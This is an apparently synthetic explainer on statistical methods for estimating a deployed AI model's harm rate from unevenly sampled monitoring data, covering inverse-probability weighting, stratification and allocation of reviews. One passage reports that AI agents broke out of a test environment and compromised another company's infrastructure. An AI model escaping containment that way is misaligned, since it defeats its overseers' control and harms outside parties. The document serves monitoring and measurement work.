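# Estimating a deployed AI model's average harm rate from unevenly sampled monitoring data

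## What is a deployed model's harm rate, and why can a plain average miss it?

The harm rate of a deployed AI model is the share of its use that meets a written definition of harm, such as giving dangerous medical advice or encouraging a delusion. Measuring it exactly would require checking every conversation, but in practice reviewers check only some, and those seldom resemble the whole. Reviewers check more of the conversations that involve risky topics, that users complained about, or that took place in the days after an incident. A plain average over the reviewed conversations can therefore differ from the harm rate across all use, sometimes by a large factor. Survey statisticians have worked on this problem for decades, and most of the remedies come from them.

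*Traffic* means all of the deployed model's conversations in the period of interest, or all its runs if the model works as an agent. The *monitored sample* is the set of conversations that somebody reviewed for harm, and the *grader* is the person or model that labels each one harmful or not. A conversation's *sampling rate* is the probability that it enters the monitored sample, which statisticians call its inclusion probability. If reviewers draw one in forty coding conversations at random, each has a sampling rate of 1/40, and each one they read has a *weight* of 40 because it stands for forty conversations in the traffic. A *stratum* is a group of conversations that reviewers sample as a block, such as one topic or one day.

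An estimate from a sample can be wrong because of variance or bias. If we drew the sample many times by the same procedure, the estimates would differ because each sample would contain different conversations. *Variance* measures how spread out these estimates are, and its square root, the *standard error*, expresses that spread in the same units as the estimate. *Bias* is the gap between the average of these estimates and the true rate. Reviewing more conversations reduces the variance but may leave the bias unchanged.

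### Which harm rate?

A deployed model's harm rate depends on whether one counts messages, conversations or people. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives figures for both users and messages over the same period. Possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared for about 0.07% of users active in a given week, but in only 0.01% of messages. For heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the figures were 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. For suicide, they were 0.15% and 0.05%, but the definitions also differed: the user figure covers explicit indicators of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit indicators and suicidal ideation. These figures count signs of distress in users, not bad replies by the model, so they aren't harm rates in the sense used here. They do show that the choice of unit matters, since the psychosis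 and mania figure is about seven times higher for users than for messages. User figures can be higher because someone who sends a hundred messages in a week counts as affected if just one of them qualifies.

The harm rates per conversation and per user can also change independently. Suppose 200,000 people hold a million conversations, of which 700 are harmful. The rate per conversation is 0.07% however those 700 are distributed. But 0.35% of users encounter harm if the 700 conversations involve 700 different people, and only 0.035% do if 70 people have ten each. Social media platforms also have to choose which unit to measure. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe how Pinterest measures the share of views that went to violating content, because one item may receive many views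 and another none. They treat "user reach", the share of daily users who saw at least one violating item, as a separate metric with its own sampling design.

Defining a harm rate also means choosing how to count severity. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations for "disempowerment potential", meaning their potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, on a scale from none to severe. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Signs within the conversation that such a distortion had actually taken hold appeared in 0.048%, which the researchers think is probably a lower bound because people may never come back to report what they did. A severity-weighted rate would give each level a score and average the scores over all conversations, so the result would depend on a judgment about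 how to score each level.

A failure rate on a test set also differs from a deployed model's harm rate. OpenAI scored a new version of GPT-5 as 92% compliant with its desired behaviour on more than 1,000 mental-health conversations, so 8% fell short. OpenAI chose these conversations for their difficulty and warns that error rates on them do not represent average traffic. Below, "harm rate" on its own means the share of conversations in the traffic that are harmful.

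### Why monitoring is uneven

Much of the uneven sampling is deliberate. Harm is rare, so a reviewer who reads conversations at random spends nearly all of their time on harmless ones. Developers therefore use a classifier to find the conversations more likely to be harmful. According to *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), a common way to validate a deployed classifier is to manually inspect the cases it flags in live traffic. Reviewers who check only those cases learn how many flags were right but nothing about the unflagged conversations.

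When Dobi and colleagues at Pinterest used a risk score to target sampling, the share of violating items in the sample was 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 times as high in three policy areas as when they sampled by views alone. A plain average of the targeted sample would have overstated prevalence by about the same factors. Pinterest corrects for this in its published estimates.

Users also affect which harms appear in monitoring data. Dobi and colleagues note that many harms go under-reported and that some people do not report content they went looking for. Sharma and colleagues found that moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users had submitted as feedback, but they could not rule out a change in which users sent feedback.

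After an incident, investigators concentrate on particular episodes. In July and August 2026, two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating agents that had broken out of a test environment and compromised the infrastructure of another company, Hugging Face. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a targeted investigation that covered a narrow range of internal activity. That was the right design for finding out what had happened. But if a developer added the cases from such an investigation to its ordinary monitoring sample, the average harm rate for that period would jump even if the agents' behaviour elsewhere had not changed.

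Privacy rules and technical limits prevent some conversations from being reviewed at all. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured misbehaviour in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They used only conversations from users who let their data be used to improve models, and left out Temporary Chats, employee traffic, the enterprise product, the API, the coding agent Codex and every conversation with an attached file. They say their rates best represent this "filtered slice" of traffic. An excluded conversation has a sampling rate of zero, and no reviewed conversation of the same kind can stand in for it.

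### A running example

A made-up deployment shows how much difference this makes. The model has 1,000,000 conversations in a month, on three topics. The developer worries most about personal advice and reviews one in four of those conversations, compared with one in twenty everyday questions and one in forty coding conversations. To isolate the effect of sampling, we assume that the graders make no mistakes and that the sample contains exactly the expected number of harmful conversations.

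| Topic | Conversations | Harmful | Harm rate | Sampling rate | Reviewed | Harmful among reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 600,000 | 120 | 0.02% | 1 in 40 | 15,000 | 3 |
| Everyday questions | 360,000 | 180 | 0.05% | 1 in 20 | 18,000 | 9 |
| Personal advice | 40,000 | 400 | 1.00% | 1 in 4 | 10,000 | 100 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 700 | 0.070% | | 43,000 | 112 |

The plain average of the monitored sample is 112 / 43,000, or 0.26%. That is nearly four times the true rate of 0.070%, even though every label is correct. The average is too high because personal advice, which has a high harm rate, makes up 23% of the sample but only 4% of the traffic.

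Real traffic, like the example, includes a small risky topic and a large safe one. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe disempowerment potential in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and in fewer than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of use. The contrast between advice and coding is steeper in the example, at fifty to one.

The standard error does not reveal the plain average's bias. If the developer repeated the whole draw, the number of harmful cases would typically differ from 112 by about nine, which gives the plain average a standard error of about 0.02 percentage points. The usual 95% interval, about two standard errors on each side, runs from roughly 0.22% to 0.30%. The true rate is far outside this interval because the bias, 0.19 percentage points, is about nine times the standard error.

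### The bias as a covariance

A short formula, derived in three steps, gives the size of this bias. Let the conversations in the traffic be numbered from 1 to *N*. For each conversation, let *y* be 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it is harmless, and let *π* be its sampling rate.

1. The expected number of reviewed conversations is the sum of all the *π*. The expected number of harmful ones among them is the sum of all the products *πy*, since a harmless conversation adds nothing.
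2. The plain average is therefore close to the second sum divided by the first. Dividing both by *N* turns the sums into averages over the traffic: mean(*πy*) / mean(*π*).
3. The true rate is mean(*y*). Subtracting it and putting everything over one denominator gives

   bias ≈ [mean(*πy*) − mean(*π*) · mean(*y*)] / mean(*π*).

The expression in square brackets is the covariance of sampling rate and harm, which measures how much the two rise and fall together. The bias of the plain average is this covariance divided by the mean sampling rate. *Can We Make Official Statistics with Self-Selection Web Surveys?* (Bethlehem, 2009) gives this result for people who choose whether to answer a survey. The formula is approximate because the average of a ratio is not exactly the ratio of the averages, but the difference hardly matters with 43,000 reviews.

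In the example, the mean sampling rate is 43,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.043. The mean of the products is the expected number of harmful reviewed cases divided by the total number of conversations, 112 / 1,000,000 = 0.000112. The covariance is therefore 0.000112 − 0.043 × 0.0007 = 0.0000819. Dividing by 0.043 gives 0.0019, or 0.19 percentage points, and adding this to the true rate of 0.07% gives the 0.26% that the developer saw. More intuitively, harmful conversations had an average sampling rate of 112 / 700, or 16%, compared with 4.3% for all conversations, so the plain average is 16 / 4.3, or about 3.7, times the true rate.

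Uneven sampling alone does not bias the average. If the developer reviewed far more conversations on Mondays than on Tuesdays and harm were equally common on both days, the covariance would be zero and so would the bias. A larger sample does not necessarily reduce the bias. Doubling every sampling rate in the example yields 86,000 reviews with 224 harmful cases, but the average is still 0.26% because the covariance and the mean sampling rate both double. The standard error falls from about 0.022 to 0.013 percentage points, which can make the developer more confident in an estimate that is just as wrong.

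Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, calls this the Big Data Paradox. He replaces the probability of selection with what actually happened, 1 for a recorded case and 0 for any other, which makes the formula exact for any sample, random or not. He also splits the error into three factors: the correlation between being recorded and the outcome, a term for the share of the population that was recorded, and the spread of the outcome. In the running example, a correlation of only about 0.015 is enough to nearly quadruple the estimate. For polling before the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between reporting one's vote and voting for Donald Trump. With a correlation of that size, an estimate from 2.3 million people's answers has the same mean squared error as one from a random sample of about 400.

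The plain average can also be too low. Suppose a privacy rule barred the developer from reviewing any personal advice. The developer would find 12 harmful cases among 33,000 reviews, or 0.036%, about half the true rate. Correcting for the two remaining sampling rates would not fix this, because the true rate for coding and everyday questions together is 300 / 960,000, or 0.031%. Bethlehem also gives a formula for this kind of gap, in which the bias equals the missing share of the population times the difference between the harm rates of the covered and missing parts. Here that is 0.04 × (0.031% − 1%), or about −0.039 percentage points, which is the drop from 0.070% to 0.031%. The developer cannot compute the difference between the two parts without outside information about personal advice.

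### What the developer knows about the sampling rates

Whether the bias can be removed depends less on how uneven the monitoring was than on what the developer knows about it.

In the best case, the developer set the sampling rates and recorded them. Bethlehem restates Horvitz and Thompson's classical result from 1952 that if a sample is drawn at random, and every member of the population has a known, nonzero probability of selection, an unbiased estimate always exists and its standard error can be calculated. The usual method weights each reviewed conversation by one divided by its sampling rate. A classifier can help set these rates. Pinterest uses its risk score to set the odds of a random draw and adds a small constant so that even items without a score can be selected. If reviewers instead read everything above a cut-off score and nothing below it, most of the traffic would have a sampling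 rate of zero.

Often nobody recorded the sampling rates, but they can be estimated from features that were recorded. If the developer in the example had lost its sampling settings but kept the topic labels, it could compare 15,000 reviewed coding conversations with 600,000 in the traffic and work out the rate of 1 in 40. This gives the right harm rate only if, within coding, harmful conversations were as likely to be reviewed as harmless ones. Statisticians call such selection *ignorable*, or say the data are "missing at random". *Adjustment for Biased Sampling Using NHANES Derived Propensity Weights* (2021) lists several assumptions needed to correct a volunteer sample this way, including that selection is unrelated to the outcome, given the recorded features, and that everyone had some chance of selection. The first assumption cannot be tested with the data at hand, and adjusting for the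 recorded features is not always enough. Before the Dutch election of 2006, three polls from self-selected web panels, all weighted to reduce bias, missed the parties' results by 1.3 to 2.0 seats on average, in Bethlehem's comparison, while a study based on a true random sample missed by 0.4.

Selection is hardest to correct when it depends on the harm itself, as when users report a conversation because it went badly. Suppose such reports brought half of all harmful coding conversations to the reviewers, while the total number of coding conversations reviewed stayed at 15,000. The reviewers would find 60 harmful cases instead of 3, and the harm rate for coding would appear to be 0.4% instead of 0.02%. The topic counts would not change, so a correction by topic would leave this error in the final figure. Bethlehem describes an extreme example, a 2005 Dutch book prize decided by an open web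 poll. Bible societies and Christian media campaigned for a new Bible translation that was not among the nominees, and 72% of the more than 90,000 participants chose it. Many of them had come to the poll to vote for that book, so weighting the responses by age or region would not have corrected the result.

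## How does weighting correct the average when sampling rates are known?

A developer who knows the sampling rates can undo the uneven sampling by counting each reviewed conversation as many times as its weight. In the running example, the weights for the three topics are 40, 20 and 4, and the reviewers found 3, 9 and 100 harmful conversations. The estimated number in the traffic is therefore

3 × 40 + 9 × 20 + 100 × 4 = 120 + 180 + 400 = 700.

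Dividing by 1,000,000 conversations gives 0.070%, the true rate, whereas the plain average was 0.26%. The match is exact by assumption. A real sample would give a weighted total above or below 700, and the size of the typical error depends largely on the weights.

### The Horvitz-Thompson estimator

This calculation is an instance of the estimator that Horvitz and Thompson (1952) published in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*. With *y* for harm and *π* for the sampling rate, as before,

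estimated number of harmful conversations = sum of *y*/*π* over the reviewed conversations.

The textbook chapter *Unequal probability sampling* proves in three steps that the estimator is unbiased. For each conversation in the traffic, let *R* be 1 if it enters the monitored sample and 0 otherwise.

1. The estimate equals the sum of *yR*/*π* over the whole traffic, because *R* = 0 removes every conversation that nobody reviewed.
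2. Only *R* changes from one draw to the next. Its average over repeated draws is *π*, since a conversation with a sampling rate of 1/40 enters one draw in forty.
3. Each term therefore averages *yπ*/*π* = *y*, and the whole sum averages the true number of harmful conversations.

The proof doesn't assume that conversations within a topic are alike or that the draws are independent. It also holds whatever the developer's reasons for choosing those rates. If a poor classifier set them, the estimate may be less precise, but it is still unbiased. Dobi and colleagues checked this for Pinterest's system with simulated data, making the risk score that guides the sampling progressively worse at separating violating items from harmless ones. The bias stayed below 0.3% of the true prevalence, while the confidence interval became 27% wider under moderate deterioration and 63% wider under severe deterioration.

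### Basu's elephants

Unbiasedness is a property of the average over many draws, and a developer has only one draw. The statistician Debabrata Basu illustrated this with a story in *The Circus Example* (Basu 1971). A circus owner wants to know the total weight of his 50 elephants but is willing to weigh only one. He picks Sambo, who was of average weight three years ago, and plans to multiply Sambo's weight by 50. The circus statistician objects that this isn't random sampling. They compromise on a draw that selects Sambo with probability 99/100 and each of the other 49 elephants with probability 1/4900. The draw selects Sambo, and the statistician announces that the Horvitz-Thompson estimate of the herd's total weight is Sambo's weight times 100/99. If the draw had selected Jumbo, the biggest elephant, the estimate would have been 4,900 times Jumbo's weight.

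Suppose every elephant weighs 4 tonnes, so the herd weighs 200 tonnes. The estimate is 4.04 tonnes in 99 draws out of 100 and 19,600 tonnes in the remaining one. These estimates average exactly 200 tonnes, but no single estimate is close to that.

The problem arises because the sampling rates are unrelated to the elephants' weights. The chapter *Unequal probability sampling* shows that if the sample size is fixed and each unit's sampling rate is exactly proportional to its value, every sample gives the correct total. Setting such rates would require knowing the values in advance, but a developer can get closer to this by reviewing risky topics more often. In the running example, the topic with the most harm has the smallest sampling weight.

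If the developer had reviewed only one coding conversation in a thousand, then in about 89% of months the reviewers would have found none of the 120 harmful ones, and coding conversations would have added nothing to the estimate. In the other months they would have added 1,000 or more. Their average contribution across all months would still be 120. Statisticians sometimes cap weights this large, which makes the estimate steadier but introduces some bias.

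### Dividing by the sum of the weights

Jaroslav Hájek, who discussed Basu's example in 1971, proposed using a ratio. Its general form, as Datta and Polson (2026) recount in *Inverse Probability Weighting*, uses a second quantity with a known total, which for the circus could be the elephants' weights three years ago. The owner would multiply the herd's old total weight by the selected elephant's present weight divided by its old weight. This gives a sensible estimate whichever elephant is selected.

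The simplest version uses the number 1 as the second quantity:

estimated harm rate = (sum of *y*/*π*) / (sum of 1/*π*), with both sums over the reviewed conversations.

The denominator, the sum of the weights, estimates the number of conversations in the traffic. Statisticians call this ratio the Hájek estimator. In the elephant example, it estimates the herd's total body weight as 50 times that of the elephant drawn, which matches the owner's original plan if that elephant is Sambo. The estimator is slightly biased because it divides one random quantity by another. According to *Worth Weighting?* (2017), the bias for independent draws shrinks in proportion to one over the expected sample size, and with 43,000 reviews it is negligible.

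The two estimators give identical results if the developer takes exactly 15,000 coding conversations, 18,000 everyday questions and 10,000 personal-advice conversations, because the weights then add up to 1,000,000. They can differ if monitoring software instead selects each conversation independently, with a set probability for each type. The number of reviews then varies, and the sum of the weights varies around 1,000,000 with a standard error of about 5,500.

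Khan and Ugander (2021), in *Adaptive normalization for IPW estimation*, give a formula that covers both estimators under this kind of independent sampling. Write *μ* for the true harm rate. In large samples, the variance is proportional to the average over the traffic of

((1 − *π*)/*π*) · (*y* − *λμ*)²,

where *λ* is 0 for Horvitz-Thompson and 1 for Hájek. So the Horvitz-Thompson estimate scatters according to the size of *y* itself, and the Hájek estimate according to the distance of *y* from its mean. When harm is rare, the mean is nearly zero and the two are almost the same. In the running example both have a standard error of 96.4 harmful conversations, and Hájek's is larger by about 0.01.

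The two estimators differ sharply if the developer uses the same data to estimate the share of *harmless* conversations. Nearly every *y* is now 1, so any chance surplus of reviews raises the Horvitz-Thompson estimate. Its standard error is 0.55 percentage points, and the estimate could easily be 100.4%. Hájek's standard error is 0.01 percentage points, nearly sixty times smaller. Simulations by Datta and Polson show the same pattern. The mean squared error of Horvitz-Thompson (its average squared distance from the truth) was 4.3 times Hájek's when the outcome occurred with probabilities between 0.6 and 0.9, but only 1.6 times Hájek's when the probabilities were between 0.1 and 0.4.

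Statisticians usually recommend the Hájek estimator. Datta and Polson quote a standard textbook by Särndal and colleagues that calls it "usually the better estimator", even when the population size is known. But *Optimal Control Variates for Survey Sampling and Causal Inference* (2026) notes that it is not guaranteed to reduce the variance. Khan and Ugander find that a positive correlation between outcome and sampling rate favours a *λ* below 1, and monitoring aimed at risky topics produces that correlation. They also propose choosing *λ* from the data, which in large samples never does worse than either estimator. Here the best *λ* is about 0.44, which would reduce the variance only from 9,300 to 9,297, so the choice hardly matters for a rare harm.

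The Hájek estimator has a more practical advantage when the number of conversations to divide by is unknown. Suppose the developer wants the harm rate among conversations in which a user mentions a medical condition. Reviewers can recognise these conversations, but nobody has counted them in the full traffic. The developer can add up the weights of the reviewed conversations of this kind and use the total as the denominator. When Dobi and colleagues break prevalence down by country or content age at Pinterest, they divide by the exact number of views if the logs supply it and otherwise estimate that number from the same sample.

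### Draws with replacement

Some systems draw one conversation at a time from the full traffic and put it back before the next draw, so the same conversation can come up twice. Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz dealt with this case in 1943. Let *p* be a conversation's probability of selection on a single draw, and *m* the number of draws. The Hansen-Hurwitz estimator is

estimated number of harmful conversations = (1/*m*) · sum of *y*/*p* over the draws.

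Each draw gives an unbiased estimate of the total number of harmful conversations, because it selects a given conversation with probability *p* and yields *y*/*p*, and the sum of *p* · *y*/*p* over the traffic is that total. The estimator averages the estimates from *m* draws. Hansen and Hurwitz were mainly interested in units of very different sizes. In *On the Determination of Optimum Probabilities in Sampling* (1949), they note that they had already shown that selecting units with probability proportional to size is sometimes advantageous.

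If the developer in the example made 43,000 draws with the same relative emphasis on the three topics, a coding conversation would have *p* = 1/1,720,000 and a weight of 1/(43,000 × *p*), or 40, as before. If a conversation is drawn twice, the Hansen-Hurwitz estimator counts it twice, whereas the Horvitz-Thompson estimator counts it once and uses the probability of at least one selection in *m* draws, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*.

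The two estimators can differ widely in variance, as an example in Penn State's online course notes, *Unequal Probability Sampling*, shows. Three farms produce 11, 6 and 25 units of wheat, 42 in all, and a statistician makes two draws with probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. Both estimators average 42 over all possible samples, but the variance is 34.67 for Hansen-Hurwitz and 146.46 for Horvitz-Thompson. The draw probabilities roughly follow the harvests, so each *y*/*p* is close to the total. Horvitz-Thompson loses this advantage when both draws pick the same farm, because its sum then has one term instead of two.

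That favours Hansen-Hurwitz once a developer has drawn with replacement, but drawing without replacement is usually better. Hartley and Rao (1962) showed in *Sampling with Unequal Probabilities and without Replacement* that drawing each unit at most once reduces variance. In the running example, the standard error falls from about 100 to 96 harmful conversations. The difference is small because the developer reviews only a small part of most topics. For the same reason, many statisticians use the simpler with-replacement variance formula as an approximation for samples drawn without replacement. Dobi and colleagues at Pinterest support both kinds of draw and report similar estimates from each, typically with slightly lower variance without replacement.

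### The stratified mean

A developer who samples by topic may never think in terms of weights for single conversations. The natural calculation is to take the harm rate among the reviewed conversations in each topic, multiply it by the topic's share of traffic, and add:

0.60 × 0.02% + 0.36 × 0.05% + 0.04 × 1.00% = 0.012% + 0.018% + 0.040% = 0.070%.

This is the stratified mean. It is the same calculation as the weighted sum because every conversation in a stratum has the same weight, which is the stratum's size divided by the number of reviews in it. For coding, the stratified mean multiplies 3/15,000 by 600,000 conversations, and the weighted sum multiplies 3 by 600,000/15,000. Both give 120.

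The method goes back to Neyman (1934). *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* compared stratified random sampling with purposive selection. At the time, statisticians often tried to build a sample that was a miniature of the population. According to The Survey Statistician (2023), Neyman's paper showed the benefits of stratified random sampling over this practice and is generally considered the start of modern sampling theory. A sample does not need to have the same makeup as the traffic if the stratum sizes are known.

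Sampling rates can also vary within a stratum. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, describe a method for checking deployed classifiers with few labels. They divide the cases into strata and, within each stratum, sample cases more often when a score suggests an error. They weight the sampled cases to correct for the unequal chances of selection, then combine the stratum estimates in proportion to stratum size. The combined estimate is unbiased as long as every case has some chance of selection.

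### The standard error of a stratified estimate

For a simple random sample of *n* conversations from a stratum of *N*, the variance of the estimated number of harmful conversations is

*N*² · (1 − *n*/*N*) · *S*²/*n*.

*S*² is the variance of *y* within the stratum, which for a yes-or-no label is very nearly the stratum's harm rate times one minus that rate. The factor (1 − *n*/*N*) reduces the estimate's variance as the reviewed share grows, and reaches zero when reviewers read everything. Because the draws in different strata are independent, the variances of the strata's contributions to the estimate add.

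| Topic | Harmful found | Weight | Estimated harmful | Variance | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 3 | 40 | 120 | 4,679 | 50% |
| Everyday questions | 9 | 20 | 180 | 3,418 | 37% |
| Personal advice | 100 | 4 | 400 | 1,188 | 13% |
| All | 112 | | 700 | 9,285 | 100% |

The square root of 9,285 is about 96, so the estimate is 700 harmful conversations with a standard error of 96. This is a rate of 0.070%, with a 95% interval from about 0.051% to 0.089%. The interval contains the true rate, unlike the one around the plain average. However, weighting increases the standard error relative to the estimate, from about 8% for the plain average to about 14%.

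Half of the variance comes from three coding cases. When harm is rare, each harmful case adds roughly its weight times one less than its weight to the variance, which is 40 × 39 = 1,560 for a coding case and 4 × 3 = 12 for a personal-advice case. One coding case adds as much variance as 130 personal-advice cases. If the sample had happened to include four harmful coding conversations instead of three, the estimate would have been 740. One more harmful personal-advice conversation would have raised it only to 704.

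Such small counts also make the standard error unreliable. In about one draw in twenty, the reviewers would find no harmful coding conversations. The estimate would then be about 580, and the calculated standard error would fall to 68, because the formula would use a harm rate of zero for coding. The developer would therefore underestimate the harm and be too confident in the estimate.

### When a conversation can reach reviewers by two routes

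Developers often review a random sample of conversations alongside a queue of conversations flagged by a classifier. A flagged conversation then has two chances of being reviewed, and its sampling rate has to include both. That rate is one minus the probability that the conversation is never selected, which is how the Penn State notes compute inclusion probability.

Suppose a classifier flags 6,000 of the coding conversations, including 80 of the 120 harmful ones. Reviewers read a random half of the flagged conversations in addition to the random sample of 1 in 40 coding conversations. If the two samples are drawn independently, a flagged conversation is missed by both with probability 39/40 × 1/2 = 0.4875. Its combined sampling rate is therefore 0.5125, and its weight is 1/0.5125, or about 1.95. An unflagged conversation keeps its weight of 40.

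On average, the random sample contains three harmful conversations, two of them flagged. The queue yields 40, one of which is also in the random sample, so the reviewers find 41 different flagged cases and one unflagged case.

| Weighting | Calculation | Estimated harmful coding conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Combined rate for flagged cases | 41 × 1.95 + 1 × 40 | 120 |
| Each route weighted by its own rate, results added | 3 × 40 + 40 × 2 | 200 |
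| Random-sample rate for all cases | 42 × 40 | 1,680 |
| Queue for flagged cases, random sample for the rest | 40 × 2 + 1 × 40 | 120 |

The figure of 200 counts the flagged harm twice. The random sample already represents all 120 harmful conversations, including the 80 flagged ones, and the queue adds those 80 again. The figure of 1,680 arises when the developer keeps the cases from the queue but ignores the queue when calculating their weights. Each flagged case then represents forty conversations instead of about two.

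The calculation in the last row avoids combined rates by treating flagged and unflagged conversations as two strata. It is also unbiased, though it ignores flagged conversations that only the random sample picked up. With either method, the developer needs to know whether the classifier flagged each conversation in the random sample. If the records mark flags only for conversations that came through the queue, the developer can't tell whether a case from the random sample should have a weight of 40 or 1.95.

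User reports can be a third route, even if nobody knows why some people report a bad conversation and others do not. The developer needs to know only the probability that a reviewer reads a reported conversation, not the probability that a user reports it. If reviewers read every reported conversation, each has a sampling rate of 1 and a weight of 1, and the random sample covers the unreported conversations. For example, if users report 60 of the 120 harmful coding conversations, those count as 60, and the random sample represents the other 60.

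### The rate must be on record and above zero

Weighting relies on the sampling rate in force when each conversation was drawn. Using the month's average rate instead can give the wrong estimate. Suppose the developer reviewed one in eight personal-advice conversations during the first half of the month and, after an incident, three in eight during the second. With 20,000 conversations in each half, that makes 10,000 reviews, or one in four overall. If 80 harmful conversations took place in the first half and 320 in the second, the reviewers would find 10 and 120. Weighting each half by the inverse of its own rate gives 10 × 8 + 120 × 8/3 = 400, which is correct. Using the monthly average of one in four gives 130 × 4 = 520, which is 30% too high.

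Developers often cannot reconstruct sampling rates later, because the classifier that set them has since changed. Pinterest therefore stores the information needed to calculate them with each day's run. Dobi and colleagues explain that every item gets a priority *w* based on its views and its risk score. For each item, the software draws a random number *U* between 0 and 1 and computes −log(*U*)/*w*. It keeps the items with the smallest results, up to the day's labelling budget, so items with a higher priority are more likely to be kept. The system saves the largest result among the kept items, *τ*, and an item's sampling rate is approximately 1 − exp(−*wτ*).

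The other condition is that every conversation has a sampling rate above zero. If a conversation's rate is zero, its *y* is missing from every possible estimate, and the third step of the proof fails. Zero rates can arise by accident, such as when reviewers work down a queue from the highest risk score and stop when their shift ends. Adding a small random sample from all traffic fixes this, although the few harmful cases in that sample will have large weights.

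A developer cannot fix zero rates that come from privacy rules in this way. Suppose 200,000 of the million conversations belong to users who do not allow review, and these contain 280 of the 700 harmful ones. Weighting recovers the other 420 on average. The Horvitz-Thompson estimator divides by the full 1,000,000 and gives 0.042%, which treats every conversation closed to review as harmless. The Hájek estimator divides by the sum of the weights, 800,000, and gives 0.0525%, which assumes that the closed conversations are harmful at the same rate as the rest. Both estimates are below the true rate of 0.070%, but the developer can still publish 0.0525% as a sound estimate for the conversations open to review.

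## Where should a limited number of reviews be spent?

Uneven monitoring biases the plain average, but once weighting has corrected it, the estimate can be more precise than one from even monitoring. Suppose the developer in the running example had drawn 43,000 conversations at random from the whole traffic. With the traffic treated as a single stratum, the variance of the estimated number of harmful conversations is

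1,000,000² × (1 − 0.043) × 0.0007 / 43,000 ≈ 15,600,

which gives a standard error of about 125. The developer's actual sample, which favours personal advice, has a standard error of 96. To reach 96 with purely random draws, the developer would have to review about 70,000 conversations.

A random sample of 43,000 would contain only about 30 harmful conversations, each representing about 23. Personal advice has 400 of the 700 harmful conversations, and reviewing a quarter of it lowers its contribution to the variance from about 8,800 to 1,200. But coding's contribution rises from about 2,700 to 4,700, because each reviewed coding conversation now represents 40. Almost all of the gain comes from reviewing topics at different rates. If the developer grouped the traffic by topic but reviewed 4.3% of every topic, the standard error would still be 124.

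### The best split between topics

The best split of reviews across strata follows from the variance formula for a stratified estimate. For a stratum with *N* conversations, *n* reviews and standard deviation *S*, the formula gives *N*²*S*²/*n* − *NS*², and only *N*²*S*²/*n* depends on the number of reviews.

1. One more review in a stratum lowers its variance by about *N*²*S*²/*n*².
2. If this gain is larger in one stratum than in another, moving a review to the first stratum lowers the total variance.
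3. No move helps once the gain is the same everywhere, which happens when *NS*/*n* is the same in every stratum.

The number of reviews in each stratum should therefore be proportional to *NS*, where *N* is the stratum's size and *S* is its standard deviation. This is called Neyman allocation, after Neyman's 1934 paper on stratified sampling. For a rare harm, *S* is close to the square root of the harm rate.

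| Topic | *N* × *S* | Best number of reviews | Best sampling rate | Rate in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 8,484 | 17,786 | 1 in 34 | 1 in 40 |
| Everyday questions | 8,048 | 16,871 | 1 in 21 | 1 in 20 |
| Personal advice | 3,980 | 8,343 | 1 in 4.8 | 1 in 4 |
| All | 20,512 | 43,000 | | |

This split has a standard error of about 95, barely better than the developer's 96. Many other splits come close, and even an equal split among the three topics gives 100. But some splits are much worse. If the developer reviewed every personal-advice conversation and divided the remaining 3,000 reviews equally between the other two topics, reviewers would find about 401 harmful conversations, but the standard error would be about 300 because the few harmful cases from coding and everyday questions would have weights of 400 and 240.

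If reviews take longer for some topics than others, the developer should compare the gain per hour instead of per review. The best number of reviews for each topic is then proportional to *NS* divided by the square root of the time per review. A topic whose transcripts take four times as long to read should get half as many reviews as another topic with the same *NS*.

Neyman allocation depends on the harm rates that the developer is trying to measure. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro consider it generally infeasible for monitoring deployed classifiers, because estimating the variance in each stratum would take many labels. But a developer who monitors every month can use last month's estimates to guide this month's split, and those estimates need not be accurate. For example, if the developer believed that the harm rate for coding was 0.005%, a quarter of its true value, the resulting split would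 give a standard error of 101.

An estimate of zero is more dangerous because the formula would then assign coding no reviews the following month. Reviewers find no harmful coding conversations in about one month in twenty. It is safer to give the formula an upper limit on the harm rate. With no harmful cases in 15,000 reviews, the 95% upper limit is about 3/15,000, or 0.02%.

The best split for one harm may also be poor for another. Suppose the developer used the same 43,000 reviews to estimate how often the model writes malicious code, and all 700 cases were in coding conversations. The standard error would be about 165 cases, compared with 125 for a random sample.

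### Sampling by predicted harm

A classifier can distinguish between conversations within a topic, so that each has its own sampling rate. *Importance sampling* draws cases more often where they are likely to matter for the estimate, then weights each by the inverse of its sampling rate to correct for the uneven selection. Let *r* be the chance that a conversation is harmful, given what the developer knows before reviewing it, and let *π* be its sampling rate. If the software selects conversations independently, the expected variance of the estimated number of harmful conversations is the sum of *r*(1/*π* − 1) over the traffic. A small increase in *π* reduces this sum by about *r*/*π*² times the increase. For a given expected number of reviews, the variance is lowest when *r*/*π*² is equal for all conversations with rates below 1, so the best rates are proportional to √*r*, up to a maximum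 of 1.

*Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) gives a more general version for studies that also have a model's prediction of each label. The best sampling rate is proportional to the square root of the prediction's expected squared error. Without a model, the prediction is zero for every conversation, so the expected squared error is *r*.

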